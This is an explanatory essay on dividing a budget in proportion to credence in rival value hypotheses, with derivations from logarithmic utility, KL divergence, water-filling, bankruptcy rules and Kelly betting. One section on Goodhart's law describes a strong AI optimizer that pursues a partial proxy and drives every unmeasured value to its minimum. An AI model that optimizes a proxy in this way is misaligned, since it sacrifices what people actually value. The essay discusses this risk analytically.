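# Logarithmic utility, Kelly betting and splitting resources in proportion to credence in rival values

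## Dividing a budget between rival views of what is valuable

Proportional allocation is a rule for an agent that has a fixed stock of resources and is unsure what is worth spending it on. The agent estimates the probability that each candidate account of what is valuable is correct, and gives each account that fraction of the resources. An account with a 30% chance of being right gets 30% of the money. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, report that philanthropists already hand out billions of dollars in roughly this way, and that philosophers had not examined the practice. The same arithmetic appears in gambling, where a bettor who wants money to grow as fast as possible over many races can spread it over the horses in proportion to each horse's chance of winning.

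Splitting a budget in proportion to credence is a simple rule that looks fair. Whether it is a good rule depends mainly on how much good each extra unit of resources does, which the rule leaves out.

### Hypotheses, credences and utilities

A *value hypothesis* is a possible account of what is valuable, expressed as a *utility function*, which gives every outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. The agent's *credence* in a hypothesis, written p, is the probability it assigns to that hypothesis. Credences sum to 1 over the hypotheses considered. The *budget* is the fixed stock of resources (money, land, hours of work), and a hypothesis's *share* is the fraction of the budget it receives. "Giving units to a hypothesis" means spending them on whatever is valuable if that hypothesis is true.

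Suppose a foundation with 100 units to spend is considering three hypotheses about what is valuable. Only human health matters under hypothesis A, only animal welfare under B, and only the survival of wild landscapes under C. The trustees have credence 0.6 in A, 0.3 in B and 0.1 in C. These hypotheses are cruder than anything a sensible person believes, but they keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

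For simplicity, the set-up assumes that the trustees can divide the budget as finely as they like and that money spent on one cause neither helps nor harms the others. Many moral choices fail the first condition. Kaczmarek and colleagues give the example of a runaway trolley that will kill two strangers unless a bystander pushes a man into its path. The bystander cannot push him 10% of the way to satisfy a theory in which they have 10% credence.

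To compare ways of spending the budget, the trustees need a way to combine three utility functions. The orthodox method is to maximize *expected utility*, the sum of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson in which only the facts are in doubt. Jill, a physician, has a patient with a minor skin complaint and three drugs to choose from. One will relieve the condition without quite curing it. One of the other two will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. If a perfect cure has a utility of 100, partial relief 90 and death −100, each of the unidentified drugs has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, and the safe drug has 90. Jill should prescribe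 the safe drug, although she is certain that one of the other two would be better.

A divided budget is like the safe drug in that the trustees know in advance it isn't the best option. Whichever of A, B and C is true, the foundation would have done better to give the whole budget to that hypothesis.

Applied to value hypotheses, the formula keeps its shape. The trustees work out how good a given split is if A is true, if B is true and if C is true, and then average the three numbers using their credences as weights:

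expected utility = 0.6 × U_A + 0.3 × U_B + 0.1 × U_C

### How much an extra unit is worth

The best split depends on how utility grows as a hypothesis receives more of the budget. Under *linear* returns, each unit adds as much as the one before, so the ninetieth unit spent on clinics does as much good as the first. Under *diminishing* returns, later units add less, which is the more familiar pattern in practice because a sensible foundation builds its first clinic where people need it most.

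The natural logarithm, written ln, is a diminishing curve with a simple defining habit: every doubling adds the same amount.

| Units received | Linear utility | Logarithmic utility (ln) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.30 |
| 20 | 20 | 3.00 |
| 40 | 40 | 3.69 |
| 80 | 80 | 4.38 |

Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of resources adds about 0.69 to utility, so going from 40 units to 80 adds as much as going from 10 to 20, though it takes four times as many units. Every halving subtracts the same amount. One unit gives a utility of 0, a hundredth of a unit gives about −4.6, and utility falls without limit as the amount approaches zero. Anyone who adopts logarithmic utility for a hypothesis therefore makes the strong assumption that leaving it with nothing is worse than any finite loss.

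### Three ways to split 100 units

The trustees could give everything to the hypothesis they find most likely, divide the budget 60/30/10 to match their credences, or give each hypothesis a third. Units that go to a false hypothesis are wasted. If B is true, for instance, the 60/30/10 split wastes the 60 units spent on clinics and the 10 spent on wilderness. The table counts the units that are not wasted.

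| Split (A / B / C) | Useful units if A is true | If B is true | If C is true | Average, weighted by credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 46 |
| 33⅓ / 33⅓ / 33⅓ | 33⅓ | 33⅓ | 33⅓ | 33⅓ |

Giving everything to the favourite has clearly the highest value in the last column. But that column shows expected utility only if returns are linear under all three hypotheses and a well-spent unit counts for the same amount whichever hypothesis is true. Under both assumptions there is no case for diversifying, because each unit moved from A to B, from the first to the last, gives up 0.6 of a useful unit in expectation to gain 0.3. Kaczmarek and colleagues get the same all-or-nothing answer, with credences of 60% and 40%, for Jane, the hesitating donor in their case "Torn Up".

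An agent can reach the same split without the calculation by acting on the moral theory it finds most probable and ignoring the rest. The philosopher Ted Lockhart named this proposal "My Favorite Theory". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is reckless, because an agent with 49% credence that some species of animal has moral standing would still do that species massive harm for a very slight benefit to a human being. The advice also depends on how finely the agent distinguishes theories. Suppose the trustees notice that hypothesis A is really three hypotheses, each with credence 0.2, which differ only over how to rank a few rare diseases. B, at 0.3, now takes the whole budget, although the trustees are exactly as confident as before that human health is what matters. Johan Gustafsson, who had defended the proposal with Olle Torpman in 2014, recanted in 2022 because it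 can recommend a series of choices that is worse in expectation than an available alternative according to every theory the agent takes seriously.

Expected utility favours a 60/30/10 split, in proportion to credence, only if returns diminish at a particular rate. Kaczmarek and colleagues support the proportional split but regard any agreement between it and expected utility as a coincidence. They defend it without averaging across hypotheses, by arguing that each hypothesis has a claim on part of the budget. Both defences need an assumption beyond the credences themselves.

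Splitting the budget into equal thirds is the natural choice for someone who thinks the credences are too unreliable to act on. Similarly, *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* notes that many people seem to think dividing their savings equally among all the available options is a sensible response to risk. But a trustee who thinks the credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are worthless should replace them with better ones. If the new credences are a third each, the proportional split is also equal thirds.

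A better defence of equal thirds rests on the worst case alone. Equal thirds guarantees 33⅓ useful units whatever is true, against 10 for the proportional split and none for backing the favourite. But *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that anyone who ranks options by their minimum over several utility functions needs a good reason, and that any such reason can be built into a weighted average, where it can be traded off against other gains. Equal thirds is also as sensitive as My Favorite Theory to how the hypotheses are divided up. If A is split into three hypotheses, the list has five, and human health gets three-fifths of the budget instead of one-third. The proportional split avoids this problem, since three shares of 20 still add up to 60 units.

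### Uncertain facts and uncertain values

Jill's problem and the trustees' problem look alike, and some philosophers think this is reason enough to treat them alike. William MacAskill and his co-authors argue that since expected utility is the standard treatment of uncertainty about facts, its analogue should be the standard treatment of uncertainty about morality. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, distinguish *epistemic* uncertainty, which concerns the state of the world, from *axiological* uncertainty, which concerns the nature and scope of the agent's own values.

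The foundation faces both kinds of uncertainty. Trustees who were certain of hypothesis A might still not know whether vaccines or mosquito nets save more lives per unit spent, but a field trial could settle that by counting lives saved. No field trial can show whether A or B is true, and the two hypotheses have no obvious common measure. Multiplying every number in a utility function by ten doesn't change how it ranks options, including risky ones, so the function has no natural unit. But multiplying only B's numbers by ten changes the average across the hypotheses. With linear returns, a unit of the budget given to B would then add 0.3 × 10 = 3 in expectation, against 0.6 for A, and the whole budget would move from clinics to animals. To rule this out, the trustees need an *intertheoretic comparison*, a judgement that a gain according to one hypothesis is larger or smaller than a gain according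 to another. Gamblers don't need such a judgement because all their payoffs are in dollars. Whether intertheoretic comparisons make sense is among the main disputes in the field.

Kaczmarek and colleagues question whether an agent should respond to conflicting moral theories by looking for the best gamble, as it would when the facts are uncertain. They find it more attractive to look for the best compromise. They offer this as an intuition, but it explains why splitting the budget appeals to people who would never split a bet between two horses for the sake of fairness.

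A more radical position is that credences in moral theories have no bearing on what anyone ought to do. Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman hold versions of this view, on which what an agent ought to do depends on the true moral principles and the agent's beliefs about non-moral facts. The usual reply is that people have to make decisions without knowing which moral principles are true. Any rule that divides a budget by credence in rival values assumes that this reply is right.

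More thinking can sometimes remove the need for a split. London and Mohseni describe an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange. When they talk, they learn that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so they don't need to halve the orange, which had seemed the fair answer. London and Mohseni also prove that, under fairly general conditions, an agent should expect to gain by refining its values before it acts. Trustees with time to spare should therefore ask whether clinics, animals and wilderness really compete for the same units. The running example assumes that they have asked and found that the three do compete.

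### Why strong optimizers make the question pressing

The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart's original wording was narrower. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes him as claiming that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". For example, when a university department rewards publication counts, its researchers publish more, and after a while they do so by publishing the same paper several times.

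Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a small model of what happens when an optimizer pursues only part of what is valuable. True utility is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty, and limited resources impose the constraint 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best attainable state has about 3.32 of each, for a total near 6.64. An optimizer that maximizes happiness alone ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, because beauty uses up resources and adds nothing to its score. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that when resources are limited in this way, maximizing a partial measure drives everything outside the measure to its lowest possible value. Neth notes that whether this makes things worse overall depends on the starting point. Starting from 3 of each, the total falls from 6 to 4.25, but starting from 2 of each, it rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25.

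An agent that spends its entire budget on its best guess about value is in the same position as that optimizer. If the trustees spend everything on A, animals and wilderness get nothing, despite a 40% chance that one of them is what matters. A half-hearted foundation would probably leave them a little by accident, but a very capable agent would spend every leftover unit on clinics. This is why Manheim and Garrabrant think the extra optimization power of artificial intelligence makes Goodhart effects especially important there. Giving the agent several hypotheses does not solve the problem by itself. *Value learning* describes Daniel Dewey's 2011 proposal to give an artificial agent a pool of possible utility functions and a probability for each. If those functions are linear in resources and equally easy to satisfy, the agent will still spend everything on the most likely one.

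Splitting the budget also doesn't protect a value that is missing from the list. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* calls the relevant assumption realizability, meaning that at least one of the agent's hypotheses is true. If the trustees have overlooked what actually matters, a 60/30/10 split neglects it just as much as a 100/0/0 split.

The proportional split raises three separate questions. The first is when maximizing expected utility produces shares equal to credences, which is a mathematical question about the shape of utility functions. The second is whether something else could justify the same shares, such as a bargain between imaginary representatives of the hypotheses, each of whom starts out owning a proportional part of the budget. That argument depends on entitlement, and it can succeed even if no one knows how fast returns diminish. The third is whether an agent unsure of both its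 utility functions and entitlement should adopt the proportional split as its default. A theorem about logarithms does not settle this, since the agent's utilities may not be logarithmic, but a rule that is only roughly right could still be a sensible starting point.

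## Why logarithmic utility gives each hypothesis a share equal to its credence

Suppose that under each of the foundation's three hypotheses, utility is the logarithm of the units that hypothesis receives. The split with the highest expected utility is then 60/30/10, the same as the credences. One short proof compares the value of the last unit spent on each cause, and another calculates how much expected utility any other split loses.

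### Balancing the last unit

Write p_i for the credence in hypothesis i, x_i for the units it receives and B for the budget. The trustees' problem is to

maximize Σ p_i ln x_i, subject to Σ x_i = B

where Σ means adding up over the hypotheses.

The slope of ln x is 1/x, so an extra unit adds about 1/60 to utility if a hypothesis already has 60 units, and about 1/10 if it has 10. That gain counts only if the hypothesis is true, so the expected gain from an extra unit for hypothesis i is about p_i/x_i. With an equal split, this is 0.018 for A, 0.009 for B and 0.003 for C. Moving one unit from wilderness to clinics therefore raises expected utility by about 0.015. The trustees should keep moving units until the three values are equal, which happens at 60/30/10, where each is 0.01.

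The standard way to write this down uses a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as a price on units of the budget:

L = Σ p_i ln x_i + λ(B − Σ x_i)

At the best split, the derivative of L with respect to each x_i is zero. That gives p_i/x_i = λ, or x_i = p_i/λ. Since the credences sum to 1, the amounts sum to 1/λ, and this has to equal B. So λ = 1/B and

x_i = p_i B

The logarithm curves downwards everywhere, so there is no other maximum.

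Under logarithmic utility, doubling a hypothesis's credence doubles the expected value of its next unit, and doubling its resources halves that value. These effects cancel, so a hypothesis with twice the credence gets exactly twice the units. This would not hold if the slope of utility fell faster or more slowly than 1/x, where x is the hypothesis's resources.

### What every other split costs

Let s_i = x_i/B be the share that goes to hypothesis i. Since ln(s_i B) = ln s_i + ln B, expected utility is ln B plus the expected log share, Σ p_i ln s_i. Two quantities from information theory describe that second term. The *entropy* of the credences,

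H(p) = −Σ p_i ln p_i

measures how uncertain the trustees are. It is zero when they are sure of one hypothesis and largest when all the credences are equal. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

D(p‖s) = Σ p_i ln(p_i/s_i)

measures how far the shares are from the credences. Writing out the sums shows that

Σ p_i ln s_i = −H(p) − D(p‖s)

The trustees can't change H(p) by moving money around, so the best they can do is to make the divergence as small as possible. According to Gibbs' inequality, the divergence is never negative and is zero only when s = p. The proof needs one fact about logarithms, that ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Put t = s_i/p_i, multiply by p_i and add up:

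−D(p‖s) = Σ p_i ln(s_i/p_i) ≤ Σ (s_i − p_i) = 1 − 1 = 0

So the best shares are the credences, and any other split lowers expected utility by its divergence from them. Permuter, Kim and Weissman (2008) prove the equivalent result for bets on horses with a similar argument in *On Directed Information and Gambling*.

Divergence is measured in *nats*, the units of natural logarithms, which can be converted into money. Multiplying the whole budget by some factor adds the natural logarithm of that factor to utility whichever hypothesis is true, so a loss of d nats is equivalent to multiplying the budget by e^−d.

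| Split (A / B / C) | Cost in nats | Equivalent loss of budget |
|---|---|---|
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 0 | none |
| 55 / 30 / 15 | 0.012 | 1% |
| 50 / 30 / 20 | 0.040 | 4% |
| 80 / 15 / 5 | 0.105 | 10% |
| 33⅓ / 33⅓ / 33⅓ | 0.20 | 18% |
| 98 / 1 / 1 | 0.96 | 62% |
| 100 / 0 / 0 | infinite | all of it |

The divergence of an equal split among n hypotheses is ln n − H(p), an identity in the appendix of *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (2010). For the trustees, n is 3 and H(p) is 0.90 nats, so the divergence is 1.10 − 0.90 = 0.20 nats. On average, splitting 100 units equally does as well for them as splitting 82 in proportion to their credences and throwing 18 away.

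Moving 5 units from clinics to wilderness loses the equivalent of about 1% of the budget, and the loss from a small error grows roughly with its square. It therefore matters little if credences in moral theories aren't meaningful to the second decimal place. Large mistakes are worse in one direction than the other, because divergence isn't symmetric. If the right credences are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 but the trustees act on 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02, they lose the equivalent of 27% of the budget. If the right credences are 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02 but they split the budget 60/30/10, they lose 20%. Overconfidence loses more because it gives too little to hypotheses that may well be true.

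Entropy can also be expressed as an amount of money. If the trustees could find out which hypothesis was true, they would spend all 100 units on it and get a utility of ln 100 for certain. Without knowing, the highest expected utility they can get is ln 100 − 0.90. Finding out would therefore be worth as much to them as raising their budget from 100 to 245 units.

### Productivity drops out and weight does not

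Suppose a unit of money goes a thousand times further for animals than for people. Then the utility of B is ln(1000x), where 1000 is B's *productivity*, a multiplier inside the utility function. This equals ln 1000 + ln x. The ln 1000 term is the same for every split, so it doesn't affect which split is best, and B still gets 30 units.

Under logarithmic utility, higher productivity has two effects that cancel exactly. Each unit now achieves more for the animals, but the original 30 units have already made them much better off, so further gains matter less. The split therefore stays the same, although donors usually give more to a cause when their money starts to achieve more there. Despons, Peliti and Lacoste (2022), in *Adaptive Strategies in Kelly's Horse Races Model*, find that a bookmaker's odds cancel out of a gambler's problem in the same way.

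A *weight* multiplies the whole utility function, as in w ln x, and sets how much a doubling under that hypothesis counts relative to a doubling under the others. The condition for the best split becomes w_i p_i/x_i = λ, so shares are proportional to credence times weight. If wilderness has a weight of 5 and the other two hypotheses have a weight of 1, the products are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5, which sum to 1.4, and the split changes from 60/30/10 to about 43/21/36.

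With linear utility, the two multipliers have the same effect, since 10 × x is the same wherever the 10 comes from. Multiplying B's numbers by ten therefore moved the entire budget to animals in the earlier linear example. With logarithmic utility, a tenfold weight on B gives a split of about 16/81/3, which is a big shift but still leaves something for the other two hypotheses.

Intertheoretic comparison is easier because productivity drops out, so the trustees needn't decide how many rescued hens equal one cured patient. They must still decide how much doubling the resources for animals counts against doubling the resources for people. The plain rule treats the two as equal, but nothing in the mathematics supports this. An outsider couldn't infer the weights from the trustees' spending, because credences of 0.43, 0.21 and 0.36 with equal weights would produce the same split.

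### Causes that already have money

So far each cause has started with nothing, but in practice other people already fund most of them. If hypothesis i's cause has c_i units before the trustees act, and utility is the logarithm of the total, the trustees maximize Σ p_i ln(c_i + x_i), subject to x_i ≥ 0 because they can't take money away.

Each cause's total, including what it already has, should now be proportional to credence. Suppose wilderness already has 5 units. The 105 units altogether should then be split 63/31.5/10.5, so the trustees give 63 to clinics, 31.5 to animals and 5.5 to wilderness. This brings every cause to the same level of resources per unit of credence.

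If wilderness already has 30 units, its proportional share of the total is only 13. The trustees can't take back the extra 17, so they give it nothing and divide the 100 between the other two in the ratio 2 to 1, a split of 66.7/33.3/0. Wilderness gets no new money if it already has about 11 units or more.

Engineers call this water-filling, because water poured into a vessel with an uneven bottom settles at one level and leaves any part of the bottom above that level dry. CVXR's *Water Filling in Communications*, a worked example for optimization software, uses the same objective without the credences to divide a transmitter's power among channels so that they carry as much information as possible. In TU Berlin's *KKT Conditions and Water-Filling*, very poor channels get no power. The KKT conditions, which apply generally to optimization problems with limits such as "no less than zero",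 are named after William Karush, who derived them in a little-noticed 1939 master's thesis, and Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker, who rediscovered them in 1951.

When causes already have other funding, logarithmic utility can lead a small donor to give its whole budget to one of them. Suppose clinics already have 10,000 units, animals 1,000 and wilderness 500. An extra unit is worth 0.6/10,000 = 0.00006 for clinics, 0.3/1,000 = 0.0003 for animals and 0.1/500 = 0.0002 for wilderness. Adding 100 units hardly changes these values, so the trustees should give all 100 to animals. Logarithmic utility supports dividing the causes' total resources in proportion to credence, and a donor can bring the total closer to that division by giving everything to one cause. The rule x_i = p_i B holds for an agent whose budget is the only source of funding, or who cares only about the units it provides itself.

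### When one purchase serves two hypotheses

The derivation also assumed that each unit goes to exactly one hypothesis. Kaczmarek and colleagues list the independence of the two charities as one of the features that make a proportional response attractive in their case of the hesitating donor. Many real purchases have value under more than one hypothesis. A restored wetland, for example, is good for animals and is also a wild landscape.

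Suppose a unit spent on wetlands does as much for animals as 0.6 of a unit spent on sanctuaries, and as much for landscapes as 0.6 of a unit spent on wilderness. Getting the same benefits separately would take 1.2 units. The best split is now 60 units for clinics, 15 for sanctuaries, 25 for wetlands and none for wilderness alone. In useful units, A gets 60, B gets 15 + 0.6 × 25 = 30, and C gets 0.6 × 25 = 15. That is 50% more for C than under the 60/30/10 split, and A and B lose nothing. The useful units add up to 105 from a budget of 100, so they can no longer be treated as shares that sum to 1.

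*Funding Public Projects* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2020) studies the general version, in which donors pool their contributions and fund the mix of projects that maximizes Σ C_i log u_i. Here C_i is donor i's contribution and u_i is the total value of the mix to that donor, which adds up linearly over the projects. Replacing contributions with credences gives the trustees' problem.

In their smallest example, two donors contribute one unit each. Project a is worth 1 per unit to both donors, and project b is worth 3 per unit to the second donor and nothing to the first. If each donor funds their favourite project, a and b get one unit each, and the donors' utilities are 1 and 4. The sum of the logarithms of their utilities is highest with 1.5 units for a and 0.5 for b, where the utilities are 1.5 and 3. When each donor funds their favourite, the second donor gains 1 from the first donor's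 spending on a, and the best mix uses that gain to help the first donor. The second donor is left with 3, the same as a single unit spent on b would have given them.

A weaker form of proportionality still holds. Brandl and colleagues prove that the best mix can always be divided so that each donor's contribution pays only for projects that have some value to that donor. In the wetland case, A's 60 units pay for clinics, B's 30 pay for 15 units of sanctuaries and 15 of wetlands, and C's 10 pay for the rest of the wetlands. Each donor's money is spread over projects in proportion to the utility the donor gets from each. The same mix also has a market interpretation. *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* (2026) reviews a theorem that for shared goods with linear values, and donors who count equally, maximizing the sum of logarithms gives the same outcomes as a Lindahl equilibrium. In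 this equilibrium, each person faces personal prices for the shared goods in an imaginary market, and everyone asks for the same bundle at those prices.

### The problem at zero

The logarithm falls without limit near zero, so a split that gives nothing to a hypothesis with any nonzero credence, however small, has an expected utility of minus infinity. This means such splits can't be ranked against each other. If all three hypotheses have some credence, 100/0/0 and 60/40/0 are equally bad.

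The penalty of minus infinity for giving a hypothesis nothing causes little trouble when the budget can be divided finely. If the trustees assign a fourth hypothesis, D, a credence of 0.001, they can avoid the penalty by spending a tenth of a unit on it. The problem arises when projects have a minimum cost. If the cheapest project under D costs 20 units, every affordable plan without it scores minus infinity, so the trustees must spend a fifth of their budget on a hypothesis they think is almost certainly false. A gamble that would multiply the budget by fifty but has a one-in-a-million chance of leaving wilderness with nothing also scores minus infinity.

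The usual fix is to add a positive constant c and use ln(x + c), which makes utility at zero finite (ln c). This is equivalent to treating every cause as if it already had c units, so the trustees may give some causes nothing. The choice of c strongly affects the allocation.

| Constant c | Clinics (A) | Animals (B) | Wilderness (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| 1 | 60.8 | 29.9 | 9.3 |
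| 10 | 68 | 29 | 3 |
| 20 | 73.3 | 26.7 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

As c grows, the rule shifts from proportional allocation to giving everything to the hypothesis with the highest credence, because a logarithm is nearly linear over a range that is short compared with c.

Economists have the same problem when they analyse earnings or hours worked, which are often zero. A common choice is ln(1 + x). Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, show that this still involves picking a constant, because the 1 means one of whatever unit the data use. They prove that if a treatment changes how many people have an outcome of zero, a researcher can make its estimated effect any size by changing the units. They also replicated recent papers in the *American Economic Review* that used a similar function. In half of them, multiplying the outcome by 100, as in a change from dollars to cents, changed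 the estimate by more than its original size.

The foundation's split has the same weakness: it changes with the unit of counting. If the trustees count in tens of units, their budget is 10 and ln(1 + x) gives 68/29/3. If they count in single units, the same formula and the same money give 60.8/29.9/9.3. The split also depends on productivity. Suppose the constant inside the logarithm is 10 for every cause and each unit spent on wilderness becomes ten times as productive. Wilderness's share rises from 3 to about 11, whereas under a plain logarithm it would not change.

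A tiny constant is also risky. *Dealing with Logs and Zeros in Regression Models* (2022) points out that very small constants put the emphasis on whether an outcome is zero. With c = 0.01, going from nothing to one unit is worth as much as going from 1 unit to 102. Chen and Roth advise researchers who want to give extra importance to gains from a low base to state explicitly how much a move from zero to something is worth. In the trustees' case, c = 1 makes a first unit worth as much as doubling the funds of a rich cause, and c = 10 makes it worth about as much as a 10% increase in those funds. How much a first unit is worth is a question about values that the trustees can at least discuss, though they can't derive the answer from the logarithm.

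*Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods* (2018) describes another repair, for cases where a group must choose among whole projects and someone has to get nothing. It first finds the largest set of people who can all get something, then maximizes the product of their utilities. Applied to hypotheses, that would mean maximizing the number that get something before considering their credences, which is hard to defend when the credences are 0.6 and 0.001. The paper's own alternative also adds a constant inside the logarithm. This gives good guarantees under some constraints, but no single constant works even for one simple budget limit.

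### Dividing a hypothesis into two

Proportional allocation stays the same when someone describes the same opinions more finely, whereas My Favorite Theory and equal thirds can give different allocations. If a hypothesis with credence p is split into two, with credences q and p − q, their shares are q and p − q, which sum to p. Every other hypothesis keeps its credence and therefore its share.

Suppose the trustees realize that hypothesis A combines two rival views. On one, what matters is preventing infectious disease, and on the other, it is treating mental illness. They have credence 0.3 in each. Each view gets 30 units, so human health still gets 60 in total, and animals and wilderness still get 30 and 10. Expected utility falls by 0.6 × ln 2 ≈ 0.42 nats, because if either health view is true, it has 30 units where A had 60. This loss comes from discovering the disagreement, and it gives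 the trustees no reason to move money into or out of health.

If the two versions favour exactly the same clinics, then 0.3 ln x + 0.3 ln x = 0.6 ln x and nothing changes. The theorem about donors' contributions covers the cases where the two versions overlap only partly. If no health project has any value under B or C, and no animal or wilderness project has any value under A, then health receives exactly the health hypotheses' 60 units, however much the two versions overlap.

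If shares are proportional to some other power of credence, p^k, the split depends on how the hypotheses are divided. With k = 2, the trustees' credences become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and the split is 78/20/2. Dividing A into two halves gives 0.09, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01, and health's total drops to 64. With k = ½, the same division raises health from 47 to 56. In general, two halves of a hypothesis contribute 2 × (p/2)^k = 2^(1−k) × p^k, which equals p^k only if k = 1. As k grows, the rule approaches giving everything to the favourite, and k = 0 gives equal shares, so both of those rules fail in the same way. This matters because maximising expected utility produces powers other than 1 when returns diminish faster or more slowly than under logarithmic utility.

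The test singles out proportional allocation without any reference to utility. Economists came to it through bankruptcy, where creditors' claims add up to more than the firm is worth. de Frutos (1999), in *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem*, proves that the proportional rule is the only one under which creditors can never gain by merging or splitting their claims. When there is too little to pay half of the total claims, a rival rule from the Talmud pays creditors equal amounts, but no one more than half of their claim. With 400 to divide among claims of 100, 200, 300 and 400, it pays 50, 100, 125 and 125. If the largest creditor poses as two creditors owed 200 each, the pair collects 175 instead of 125. People who draw up a list of hypotheses could exploit such a rule in the same way. A trustee who favors clinics, for example, might well list several varieties of human health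 as separate hypotheses.

Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2005), in *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*, study a related test, in which the number of claimants is fixed and they may only transfer parts of their claims to one another. Equal division passes this test because it ignores claims, but it also pays people who are owed nothing. With probabilities in place of payments and possible states of the world in place of creditors, the proportional rule becomes Bayes' rule for updating on evidence. If the trustees rule out C, Bayes' rule raises their credences in A and B to two-thirds and one-third, and the shares change to match.

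These theorems assume that shares depend only on the size of the claims and the amount to divide, so they don't apply if a trustee thinks that weights or existing funds should also matter. The constant in ln(x + c) can also make an allocation fail the test. With c = 10, health gets 68 units as a single hypothesis and 64 when split into two, unless the trustees also divide the constant between the halves.

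## Kelly betting and growth-optimal portfolios

John Kelly, a scientist at Bell Labs, solved the foundation's problem for a gambler at the races while studying communication. Claude Shannon had defined the rate at which a noisy channel carries information, but the definition had a practical meaning only for people who encode their messages before sending them. *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) showed that if a gambler receives tips over the channel and can bet at fair odds, the channel's rate also equals the fastest rate at which the gambler's money can grow.

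### The horse race

A gambler divides all their money among the horses in a race, putting a fraction b_i on horse i. If horse i wins, the bookmaker pays back o_i for each unit staked on it, including the stake, and the gambler loses the other stakes. The race therefore multiplies the gambler's wealth by b_i o_i, and the gambler bets all of it on the next race.

Wealth after many races is therefore a product of many factors, and its logarithm is a sum. If the races are independent, the law of large numbers applies to that sum, and the average gain in log wealth per race settles at its expected value:

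G = Σ p_i ln(b_i o_i) = Σ p_i ln o_i + Σ p_i ln b_i

G is the *growth rate*. In the long run, wealth grows by a factor of about e^G per race. The gambler's choices appear only in the second sum, which is the same expected log share that the foundation had to maximize. It equals −H(p) − D(p‖b), so the best fractions are b = p, and the highest growth rate is

G* = Σ p_i ln o_i − H(p)

Kelly pointed out that "the gambler ignores the posted odds in placing his bets!" The odds cancel for the same reason that productivity did.

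| Horse race | Divided budget |
|---|---|
| Horse i | Value hypothesis i |
| Probability that horse i wins | Credence in hypothesis i |
| Money before the race (the bankroll) | Budget |
| Fraction staked, b_i | Share, s_i |
| Payout per unit staked, o_i | Productivity |
| Money after the race if horse i wins | Useful resources if hypothesis i is true |
| Cash held back | Spending that is useful under every hypothesis |

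Nothing in the right-hand column corresponds to the next race, which limits what the theorems about repeated betting can justify when the uncertainty is about values. The reasons for using the logarithm also differ. The foundation assumed logarithmic utility, whereas Kelly wrote that his gambler uses the logarithm because it adds up over repeated bets, not because of how much the gambler values money.

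However, the argument depends on the gambler reinvesting his winnings. Kelly imagined a man whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. His winnings add up instead of multiplying, so he should put the whole dollar on whichever horse has the highest expected return.

### Three horses that each pay 3

Suppose horses A, B and C win with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and each pays 3 per unit staked. A Kelly bettor stakes 60%, 30% and 10% of their wealth on A, B and C respectively, for a growth rate of ln 3 − 0.898 = 0.201, or about 22% a race.

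| Stakes (A / B / C) | Wealth multiplied by, if A / B / C wins | Expected multiplier | Typical growth per race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 3 / 0 / 0 | 1.80 | ruin |
| 98 / 1 / 1 | 2.94 / 0.03 / 0.03 | 1.78 | −53% |
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 1.8 / 0.9 / 0.3 | 1.38 | +22% |
| 33⅓ / 33⅓ / 33⅓ | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1.00 | 0% |

Staking everything on the favourite gives the highest expected wealth, whether there is one race or a hundred. After 100 races it multiplies expected wealth by 1.8^100, or about 3 × 10^25. But the gambler has any money left only if A wins every race, which has a probability of 0.6^100, or about 6.5 × 10^−23. All of that expected wealth comes from this one case, in which the gambler would have about 5 × 10^47 times the original stake.

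A Kelly bettor loses 70% of their wealth in one race in ten. After 100 races, the bettor typically has about 500 million times the starting money, and roughly two-thirds of such bettors would have between 2 million and 140 billion times the starting money.

These growth rates are so high because the bookmaker is badly wrong about the horses. If a bookmaker takes no cut, the reciprocals of the payouts, r_i = 1/o_i, sum to 1 and can be read as the bookmaker's probabilities. Despons and colleagues write the growth rate in that case as

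G = D(p‖r) − D(p‖b)

so a gambler's money grows only if the gambler's stakes are closer to the true probabilities than the bookmaker's odds are. Suppose the payouts are 1.5, 4 and 12, which imply probabilities of 0.67, 0.25 and 0.08. The best stakes are still 60/30/10, but growth falls from 22% to 1% a race. The gambler puts 60% on horse A although each unit staked on it returns only 0.9 on average, because betting much less would mean heavy losses in the 60% of races that A wins.

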